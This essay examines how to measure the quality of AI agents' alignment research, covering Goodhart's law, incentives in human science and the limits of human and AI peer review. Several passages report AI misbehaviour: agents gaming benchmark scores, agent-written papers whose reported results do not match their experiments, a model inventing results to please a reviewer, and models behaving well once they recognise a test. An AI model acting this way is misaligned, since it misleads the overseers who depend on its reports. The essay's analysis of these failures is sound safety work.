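# Choosing what to measure when AI systems do alignment research

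## What an automated alignment researcher is and what its output is for

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Some of it is training, such as looking for data or a training method that stops a model from lying under pressure. Some is testing, such as building situations in which a model could gain from deceiving someone. Some is theory, such as working out what a dangerous goal would look like in a system more capable than the people overseeing it.

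An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent, or a team of them, that proposes, runs and writes up research on making AI systems safe. These agents are language models that can run code, search the literature and work for hours unattended, and they now do part of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents worked on ten known failures, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. The best training methods the agents devised reduced all ten.

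*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an early stage of automation in which agents improve models against given metrics, build test environments and monitor other models for misbehaviour, while people set the targets and draw overall conclusions from the evidence. It is less clear how much agents still need people for ideas. Chen and colleagues found that agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Much of this difference is probably due to the tasks. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a set of benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score), whereas the task in the other study was to create a benchmark.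 *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) classes the design of metrics with conceptual research, which is harder to automate than experiments because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress. For now, then, people still need to choose what to measure.

### The judgement that the research serves

Alignment research exists to help developers decide whether to train a model further, release it, or let it do research. Bowkis and colleagues call the end product of this research an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated, so if a developer gives each of many models a 5% chance of scheming, about one in twenty of them should turn out to scheme.

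The developer therefore wants the research to produce a correct judgement, even when it is bad news. Evidence that a model is dangerous is valuable because it can stop a deployment. If research fails to make a model safe and shows that it failed, everyone knows about the failure. Bowkis and colleagues most fear a body of work that looks convincing, contains errors nobody caught, and leads a developer to deploy a misaligned system with confidence. A measure that rises only when results are reassuring makes this outcome more likely.

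A developer cannot safely test whether an advanced model would do serious harm by giving it the opportunity. Researchers instead rely on indirect evidence from honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal activity, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much they can infer about the real model from each result and how to combine the results.

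Progress is usually easier to measure in capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able. A team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. Mistakes also do less harm. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that a team can try again after an error spoils a training run, but there may be no second chance after an error in the safety case for a dangerous model (the structured argument that it is safe enough to use). Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, for much of the nineteenth century before experiments corrected them. Alignment researchers cannot count on experiments to correct their mistakes before the damage is done.

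The difference between alignment and capabilities research is one of degree. Carlsmith notes that capabilities researchers also use judgement to interpret odd results and choose between experiments, and that some alignment problems do have a metric to improve.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Tasks are usually described as "crisp" or "fuzzy", terms that come from a November 2024 post on *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, the blog of Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success, so that experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Research tasks span the whole range from crisp to fuzzy.

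One alignment problem is how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes this problem as unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the full account of the same experiment. It calls such a task outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score success from the result alone, and adds that most current alignment research is not outcome-gradable.

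What Carlsmith calls normal science falls in the middle. One example he gives is the 2025 finding that training language models on insecure code made them notably misaligned. Other researchers can't use a number to settle whether that was good research, but they can repeat the experiment, propose an explanation, and test a prediction derived from it.

A question at the fuzzy end is how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about whether the next model will scheme. Carlsmith calls work like this conceptual research, meaning work that people can check mainly by thinking about it and arguing. Einstein's relativity took an enormous conceptual leap, but it does not count because experiment and mathematics could test it.

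Some fuzzy tasks are easy to grade. Almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though few can specify in words what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" only for those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding more reviewers does not correct a systematic flaw, such as a blind spot they all share.

A single project can also contain both sorts of task. In automated red teaming, an agent tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model, which produces a clear count of failures. But to get that count, the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read the transcripts. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names its test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. The model could then behave well throughout the test, and the low failure count would not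 be evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something we measure in place of something we care about but cannot measure directly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the familiar example of institutions counting citations because nobody can write down what being a good scientist amounts to. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people or systems are rewarded for it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

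An invented example shows how this can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 research reports whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. An automated scorer gets 990 of them exactly right. The other ten, scattered at random across the range, trigger a bug that adds 20 points. Across all 1,000 reports, score and quality correlate at about 0.8, so the score looks like a good proxy. If the laboratory keeps the 100 highest-scoring reports, their average quality is about 9.1. If it keeps only the top ten, it gets the ten that triggered the bug, and average quality drops to 5, no better than a random draw. Even within the top 100, the correlation is about −0.7, because the ten highest-scoring reports are on average the weakest of that group.

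El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the general case. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and examine how the correlation between M and G among the top scorers changes as selection gets stricter. The result depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If G and ξ both follow a bell curve, the correlation fades extremely slowly. If ξ has a heavy tail, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, the correlation among top scorers can become negative, and further selection then does harm.

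However, the goal can keep rising even as the measure becomes less and less informative among top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" and finds it when the goal and the discrepancy between measure and goal are both bell-shaped and the goal varies more. The paper also constructs a case in which the worst candidates have the largest errors, so pushing the measure up drives the goal to its minimum. Anyone choosing a proxy for research quality therefore needs to know how large its errors can get and which work they affect, as well as how closely it correlates with quality on ordinary work.

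Errors can also be systematic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how strong optimisation can push results outside the range in which the proxy correlated with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) adds a case in which the proxy and the goal share a cause. Being informative may make answers both longer and better, but selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. The same paper mentions systems that actively manipulate the proxy, but sets them aside because the models of 2022 were too weak to do it. Agents have since become capable of it, and Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, including agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise in the scoring. This is called reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that its designers did not intend and that does not serve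 its purpose.

### Rewarding, selecting and auditing

How badly a proxy fails depends on how a developer uses it. The developer can use it as a reward, so that agents change their work to raise it, or for selection, scoring finished outputs and keeping the highest scorers. The developer can also use it to audit, letting the score inform a judgement without choosing anything in order to raise it.

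Chen and colleagues did all three in one study. Their agents worked to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The researchers then used a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Finally, they ran Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations to draw out misbehaviour, and did not use its results to select anything. They acknowledge that the optimised score is biased upwards when compared with human ideas, because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

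Rewarding models for passing a test can have a very different result from using the test only to select among them. A forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), gives an example. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer trains without using the test and then discards the models that fail it, half of the remaining models are aligned. If the developer instead trains against the test, and a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass, training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%.

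The post compares this to finding a French speaker. You can probably find one by stopping strangers and asking them to translate a phrase, but if you put up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation, you will get whoever looks it up first.

Selection also has limits. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to just 2%. The arithmetic also assumes that each idea has an independent chance of working, which is doubtful when the same few people thought of them all. Training on a proxy is not always a mistake, either. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that the odds of alignment after a pass are the product of how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones and how common aligned models were before the test. Training on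 the test makes it worse at separating them but may make aligned models more common. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer's chance of having an aligned model would be higher than the 50% above, even if every model now passed the test. But the developer could no longer use the test to find out whether a model was aligned.

### Judging the output or the process

All of these uses involve scoring a finished output. Carlsmith distinguishes this output-focused evaluation from evaluation of the process that produced the output. For example, one can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by reading it and following the arguments, or by looking into who wrote it and how it was reviewed.

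Most real judgements depend partly on the output itself and partly on what is known about its source. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent a story that good. The same alibi would prove very little coming from a superintelligence, which could easily invent one. Similarly, a code review good enough to catch innocent mistakes may miss a bug that the author wants to hide, so the reviewer also needs some reason to trust the author. People have fewer such reasons to trust an AI agent than a colleague, so they have to rely more on checking its output.

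Chen and colleagues built some process evaluation into their study. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any result. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour, neither of which would have been detectable from the score alone.

When nobody can grade the output well, people have to rely mostly on evidence about the process. Carlsmith suggests studying how a system's behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to harder ones. For example, they could train it on physics problems of difficulty one, test it at difficulty two, and use the result to estimate how it would do at difficulty three. The method fails if the system is manipulating the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues note that even with an honest system, nobody can directly measure how well performance carries over to a task that nobody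 can grade.

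## What happens when research is rewarded by publications and citations

Universities and governments have rewarded human researchers for decades, usually by counting their publications or citations. Metascience, the empirical study of research, has found that competition on these counts has become intense. Smaldino and McElreath note in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) that junior evolutionary biologists joining France's national research agency had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

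### Paying for papers

Australia is the best-known case. From 1995, it counted universities' publications in the formula that distributed part of their research funding. An article in an obscure journal earned a university as much as an article in *Nature*. In *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (2004), Butler calculates that a publication was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002.

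Butler divided the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database of scientific papers, into four groups by their average citations per paper. She tracked Australian universities' share of the papers in each group. During the 1980s the shares changed little, apart from a rise in the third group. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, the universities' share rose by 28% in the most-cited group, 15% in the second, 55% in the third and 100% in the least-cited group.

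Other explanations for the growth do not fit well. Butler found that newly created universities accounted for less than a third of it, and that staff numbers were growing no faster than before. The increase appeared across all fields. The best evidence that the formula made universities publish more is that hospitals, government agencies and the national science organisation, none of which it covered, showed no turning point at that time.

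It is much less clear that the research got worse. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler reported that Australia had fallen from sixth to tenth in citation impact among 11 developed countries between 1988 and 1993. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström redid the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (2017) and concluded instead that both Australia's share of output and the quality of its research had improved.

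Timing is part of the dispute. In *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), Purnell reports Butler's reply that universities knew about the changes and responded before they took effect. That may explain some early movement, but it is harder to see how it explains a drop to tenth place by 1993, two years before publications affected funding. The gap to ninth place did keep widening afterwards. The reanalysis also has a difficulty. Traag points out in the review *Science of science* (2022) that researchers tend to cite others in their own country, so a country that publishes more may collect more citations even if its papers are no better. Neither side can show what would have happened to quality without the formula.

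Elsewhere, researchers' responses seem to have depended on the details of the rules. Indonesian guidelines encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed outlets but did not distinguish journal articles from conference papers, which are often quicker and easier to publish. Purnell found a shift towards conference papers in Indonesia that did not occur in any other South East Asian country.

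Italy's assessment of research from 2004 to 2010 asked universities for up to three publications per professor, deducted points for each missing one, and ignored how many authors a paper had. In *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior* (2018), Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa looked at science professors who had published nothing in that period but started publishing afterwards. At some universities, an unusually high share of these professors' papers had co-authors only from the same university. Productive colleagues may have been adding these professors' names as a favour, though they may also have been helping them back into research.

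Norway gave more points for publishing in higher-ranked outlets. According to a 2016 study that Abramo and colleagues summarise, output rose, citation impact stayed level, and researchers did not move towards the weakest journals. That suggests a fairly crude quality weighting can prevent the worst effects. But van den Besselaar and Sandström argue in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* that the study's evidence does not show that Norway's system did better than Australia's.

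A publication count can also be hard to remove. In 1999 the Australian government proposed dropping its publication measure, which it thought had probably increased volume at the expense of quality. The universities' association objected, and the government kept the measure. Butler notes that the count notionally determined how 10% of the main research fund was distributed, but for over half the universities it determined more than 10% of what they received from the fund.

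### How poor methods spread without cheating

In all these cases, people may have changed their behaviour to earn more. Smaldino and McElreath show that methods can get worse even if every researcher is honest and nobody changes their behaviour for this reason.

They simulate 100 labs. Each lab has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, which represents how rigorous its methods are. Rigour takes time, so at each time step a lab starts a new study with probability

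h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

One in ten of the new hypotheses that labs test is true. A lab confirms a true hypothesis with probability *W*, called its power, and wrongly confirms a false one with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With power set at 0.8, the formulas give the following averages over 100 time steps for a careful lab (effort 75) and a careless one (effort 15).

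| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Papers | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Papers with a true finding | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Share of papers that are wrong | 36% | 69% |

The careless lab publishes about two and a half times as many papers. It even publishes slightly more true findings, but readers can't tell which findings are true.

After each time step in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, the program picks ten labs at random and removes the oldest. It picks another ten and copies the one that has earned the most from publishing. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, with an occasional small random change. Slightly less careful labs publish more, so the program copies them more often. When Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power constant and ran the simulation for a million steps, the effort labs put into their research fell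 sharply. At the lowest possible effort, the formulas imply that 88% of published findings are false.

Replication did not prevent the collapse. Effort fell even in a version where labs could publish replications for half the credit of a new finding, and where a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit that finding had earned. When half of all studies had to be replications, effort fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

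They used a simpler simulation, without copying, to find out why. With enough replication, careful labs did better on average, but a few careless labs avoided a failed replication by luck and had the highest scores. A process that copies the top scorers will therefore keep choosing careless labs, much as picking the ten best reports in the earlier example selected those that had triggered a scoring bug.

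The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but not that it describes real science. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that careers also depend on the importance of a researcher's topic, the quality of the work and the respect of colleagues, and that in some fields this may be enough to protect standards. Their evidence from real science is 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over five decades in which methodologists repeatedly asked for larger studies. Incentives are a plausible reason why those appeals failed, but a lack of improvement falls short of the decline in methods that the model predicts.

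### Citations as a measure of quality

People can find a paper useful or interesting even when it is wrong, so citations can reward wrong papers. Citations still look like a better reward than publications because a researcher has to persuade other people that a paper is worth using.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations of 80 papers from three projects that had tried to replicate experiments in psychology, in economics, and in the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, a gap of about 16 a year. The gap did not change significantly after the failures were published, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure. Counting only citations from influential papers would not have helped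 much either. Papers citing the failed findings had on average 25.6 citations of their own, against 23.7 for papers citing the successful ones, and the difference was not significant.

Experts did better at judging which findings would hold up, and the bets they placed before the replications predicted the results well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but they say their data cannot establish a cause. They also found no significant citation gap between findings that replicated and those that didn't when they looked at the psychology project alone, and *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. Citations therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether a finding is true, but this evidence doesn't establish that heavily cited work is usually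 worse.

Citations to a paper may fall only slowly after it fails to replicate. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023), Clark, Connor and Isch studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that publishing the failure was associated with an average 14% drop in citations, so the papers still kept most of them. The drop grew over time, which may be why Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, who had at most a few years of data after each replication project, did not see one.

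Citation counts can also miss good work for years. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2016), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan examined about a million articles from 2001. They called an article novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to combinations of distant fields. Only 11% of articles made any new combination. After 14 years, the most novel 1% in each field had 40% higher odds of being among the top 1% most cited than comparable non-novel papers. In the first three years, though, they were less likely to be among the most cited, and tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain a significant advantage.

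This is also a correlation, and an unusual mix of references is only a rough sign of a new idea. Wang and colleagues judge success by citations too, so they show that early citations are a poor guide to later ones, but not whether the novel papers were correct.

### Attempts at reform

Two declarations ask institutions to rely less on such numbers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (2013) calls on them to stop judging researchers by the journal impact factor, roughly the average number of citations to a journal's papers from the previous two years. The Leiden Manifesto (2015), written by specialists in research measurement, sets out ten principles, including that numbers should support expert judgement and not replace it.

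Good evidence that either declaration changed behaviour is hard to find. Traag cites a 2019 study showing that universities still used impact factors in promotion and tenure decisions. This does not prove that the declarations failed, because universities might have used impact factors even more without them. More generally, *Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?* reports that several reviews have found little convincing evidence about the effects of research policies.

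Removing a metric from a promotion form may also come too late to affect the research. Traag describes studies in which researchers already had impact factors in mind when they chose what to work on.

Traag reports correlations between citation counts and expert review that range from 0.3 for individual papers to 0.97 for whole universities. Defenders of metrics can cite the highest figures, but those come from comparing totals, and a university that publishes more papers tends to have both more highly cited papers and more papers that reviewers admire. A developer that compared two teams of AI agents by their totals might likewise learn mainly which team had produced more papers.

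### What carries over to AI agents

A developer that rewarded agents for papers would come closer to Smaldino and McElreath's model than any university does. Among people, methods spread as students start their own labs and colleagues copy one another, which takes years. A developer can copy the highest-scoring agent exactly and immediately. It can also train agents on the score, so higher scores no longer depend on chance variation. Many human researchers care about the truth and their colleagues' opinion of them, but a developer cannot assume that similar motives in an agent would survive this training.

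Catching agents that cheat would not be enough, because the labs in the model never cheat and their research still deteriorates.

Agents can do research much more cheaply than people, but in the model this would only slightly reduce the advantage of being careless. The careless lab publishes 2.5 times as much as the careful one, partly because it works 1.2 times as fast, but mostly because each of its studies is 2.1 times as likely to give a positive result. Unlimited computing power would remove only the advantage in speed.

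Giving equal credit for negative results would help more. If every completed study counted, the careless lab's lead would shrink to 22%. This would also suit alignment research, where bad news is valuable. With both changes, an agent would gain nothing by being either careless or careful.

Because AI agents are cheap to run, they could also make replication a better safeguard than it is in human science. Smaldino and McElreath argue that some careless labs will escape detection unless others replicate every published study several times, and they consider that much replication implausible. For experiments that a program can run and score, a developer could replicate every result several times and withhold credit until it held up. Where possible, the replications would need to come from a different model or from people, because copies of the original agent may repeat its mistakes. Replication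 would not help with conceptual research, and if agents chose their own topics, rewarding replicated papers would steer them away from fuzzy problems towards crisp ones.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy mention another option, the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's design before anyone collects the data. Reviewers then cannot lower their standards for an exciting result. Chen and colleagues' agents already had to describe their methods before seeing any results, so a developer could give part of the reward at that stage.

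Citations would be a poor reward for agents even if they tracked quality better. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot wait four years to find out which papers mattered. Citations are also easy to fake. Smaldino and McElreath describe researchers who demonstrated this by writing six fake papers that cited their own work and posting them on a university server. After Google Scholar indexed the fakes, the researchers' citation scores rose dramatically. An agent that can write papers with little effort could do this thousands of times.

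## Using reviewer scores, and where they fail

Citations take years to accumulate, but reviewers can score a paper within weeks of its completion. Machine learning conferences use these scores to choose which papers to accept. One of the largest, NeurIPS, has twice tested how much its reviewers agree.

### What a review score is meant to capture

In 2014, NeurIPS reviewers gave each paper an overall score from 1 (trivial, wrong or already known) to 10 (seminal). The instructions listed four criteria (technical quality, clarity, originality and significance), and each reviewer decided how to weigh them. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the programme that year, suggest in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that different weightings may explain some of the disagreement between reviewers. They recommend scoring the criteria separately and combining them by an agreed rule.

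Separate scores would also suit alignment research. A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know whether a result is correct. An overall score can hide this, because an exciting idea can raise the score of a paper with weak evidence.

### When two committees judge the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions in 2014 to two separate committees, each with its own reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes a larger 2021 repeat of the experiment.

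| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

In 2014, two committees that each accepted 23.5% of papers at random would have disagreed on about 36% of them. The real committees did better than chance, but another committee would have rejected about half of the papers they accepted. This figure is imprecise because the sample was small. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that another committee would have accepted between 38% and 62% of the accepted papers. The 2021 experiment was five times as large and gave almost the same result. It also suggested that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, which matters to a developer who wants to keep only the best few of an agent's papers.

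Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to the scores themselves. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gave paper *i* as

y = f + b + ε

where *f* is the part of the paper's score that all reviewers share, *b* is how generous reviewer *j* is in general, and ε is that reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for ε. Once they had corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion. In a simulation based on this model, adding reviewers made decisions more consistent, with diminishing returns.

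Conference reviewing does not seem to have become clearly less consistent since then. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public reviews from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to simulate pairs of committees for each year from 2017 to 2025. The paired committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. The method probably understates disagreement, because ICLR reviewers see one another's opinions before settling on a final score.

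Agreement would not show that the reviewers were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They therefore counted the citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

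*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review: Revisiting the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* concludes that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That may be a little harsh, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation between scores and citations is harder to detect within a narrow range. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality. Still, the evidence suggests using review scores to discard weak work and not to rank good work.

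A developer comparing two agents over hundreds of papers has an easier task, because averaging the scores largely cancels out reviewers' personal opinions, though not the biases they share.

### AI-written papers under peer review

Peer review has also become a test for research agents. The best-known example is The AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 in the first round of review, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as they had planned to do with all three, but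 the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

The result shows that an AI system can write a paper that satisfies human reviewers without anyone editing the text. It is much weaker evidence that the system does good research. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The successful paper reported a negative result, which the workshop had asked for. The team reviewed the three papers itself and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

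An acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts came before it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to get AI agents to produce a paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth got into Agents4Science 2025, a venue for research with AI systems as first authors, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Anyone who saw only the conference programme would not know about the three failures.

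Agents can write papers with little effort, so a developer could also submit many and report only the acceptances. The 2021 counts that Huang gives imply that a paper rejected by one committee had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. If decisions were independent, ten such papers would have about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance. The chance would be lower for ten plainly bad papers, because the 15% average includes borderline papers.

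### AI reviewers

People cannot review everything that agents write, so some developers use AI reviewers as well. Lu and colleagues built one that combines five AI reviews into a decision and tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. Its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same figure they give for human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a reviewer accepts papers that deserve it and how often it rejects papers that don't. Two reviewers can have the same balanced accuracy but make very different mistakes. Human reviewers accepted 17% of the papers they should have rejected and rejected 52% of those they should have accepted. The AI reviewer did the reverse, accepting 52% of the papers it should have rejected and rejecting 17% of those it should have accepted. "Should have" here means according to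 the conference or the other committee. A developer that wants to avoid relying on bad research would be better off with the human pattern.

The ResearchArena study, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested AI authors and AI reviewers together. Three commercial coding agents each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, for a total of 117. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript, then scored them on ICLR's scale. The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 5.45, just above the 5.42 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for a typical human submission to ICLR 2025.

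They also ran the tool on 100 papers that ICLR had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. The accepted papers averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.52. This comparison favors the human reviewers because ICLR used their scores to decide what to accept. A fairer one would use scores from a second committee. The tool's scores are also slightly less spread out, but this explains little of the difference, since the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations for the tool and 1.9 for the human reviewers.

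*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found something similar when it compared human reviews with fully AI-written ones. The AI reviews gave higher scores than the human reviews at every level of paper quality, and the AI scores barely rose as quality improved.

A reviewer that reads only the manuscript also can't check what the agent reports. Zhang and colleagues had the three agents review all 117 papers again, this time with access to the code and experiment logs, and average scores fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Part of this drop may be due to the change of reviewer, since Codex, one of the three, gave the papers an average of 2.9, while Kimi Code gave them 5.7.

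Manual checks provide stronger evidence. According to Zhang and colleagues, reported results did not match the experiments' actual output in 34 of Kimi Code's 39 papers, 18 of Claude Code's and 4 of Codex's. Someone reading only the manuscript would have been unlikely to notice. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

An error may hardly affect the score even when it is visible in the manuscript. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) changed five reported results in each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted the altered numbers, yet scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. Removing the experiments section and every table lowered a paper's score by less than 10 points.

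The text of a review may be more useful than its score. Zhang and colleagues read the Stanford tool's reviews and judged that it recommended accepting 52% of the rejected ICLR papers but only 41% of Claude Code's, even though Claude Code's papers had the higher average score. They based some of these judgements on the tone of the review, so the percentages are approximate.

Developers can catch some errors without a reviewer. Nguyen and Bagci wrote a program that recalculates each number in a paper from the raw data whenever an agent edits the text. The program removed every error they had planted when it ran automatically, but when they only offered it to their main writing agent as a tool, as many errors remained as with no check. The program cannot check whether the agent calculated the right quantity, so someone still has to judge that.

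### Why training against a reviewer hides errors

All of these problems get worse if a developer trains agents to earn reviewers' approval. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this training makes research look correct to reviewers. It also makes the research more correct where reviewers judge well. But an agent gets the same reward whether or not it makes a mistake that reviewers miss, so the training doesn't correct that kind of mistake. Such mistakes make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

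Suppose an agent writes 100 papers. Twenty contain an obvious mistake, which reviewers catch 90% of the time. Another twenty contain a subtle one, such as a test that reveals to the model that it is being tested, which reviewers catch 10% of the time. Reviewers reject 20 of the flawed papers and miss the other 20. Now suppose that training makes each kind of mistake rarer in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. Only 2 of the next 100 papers have the obvious mistake, but 18 still have the subtle one. Reviewers now reject about 4 papers. This drop of about 80% in rejections overstates the agent's improvement, because the number of flawed papers has only halved, from 40 to 20, and about 16 of them still get through.

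In this example, training slightly reduces the number of flawed papers that get through. But if the subtle mistake makes results look more impressive, papers that contain it will earn higher scores, and training will make it more common.

Human researchers want approval too, and they also tend to make mistakes that their colleagues overlook. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents, because training optimises them more strongly for approval. They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers are not used to looking for. If agents produce far more papers, reviewers will be under pressure to spend less time on each.

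This is mostly an argument about future systems, but there is evidence that AI can raise a paper's review score without adding any evidence to the paper. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had a language model revise each of 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences over ten rounds in response to an AI review. The model could change the text but could not run new experiments. Some settings allowed only edits such as clarifying or simplifying, while another let the model invent results. The approach worked only in certain scenarios, but it raised the overall scores of 36% of the papers. Some of these papers may have become clearer. The same model wrote the reviews and made the edits, so authors who didn't know which model would review their paper might gain less.

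Reviewers may reward good writing too readily. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that among papers written without AI, those with more complex language were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue, but among AI-assisted papers, complex language was associated with weaker research. Agents would mislead reviewers who have learned to associate sophisticated prose with careful work, even if nobody had trained the agents to please reviewers.

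### Shadow evaluations

A reviewer who has spent months on the same question is harder to mislead than an ordinary conference reviewer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so the agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training. The researchers who wrote that paper then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

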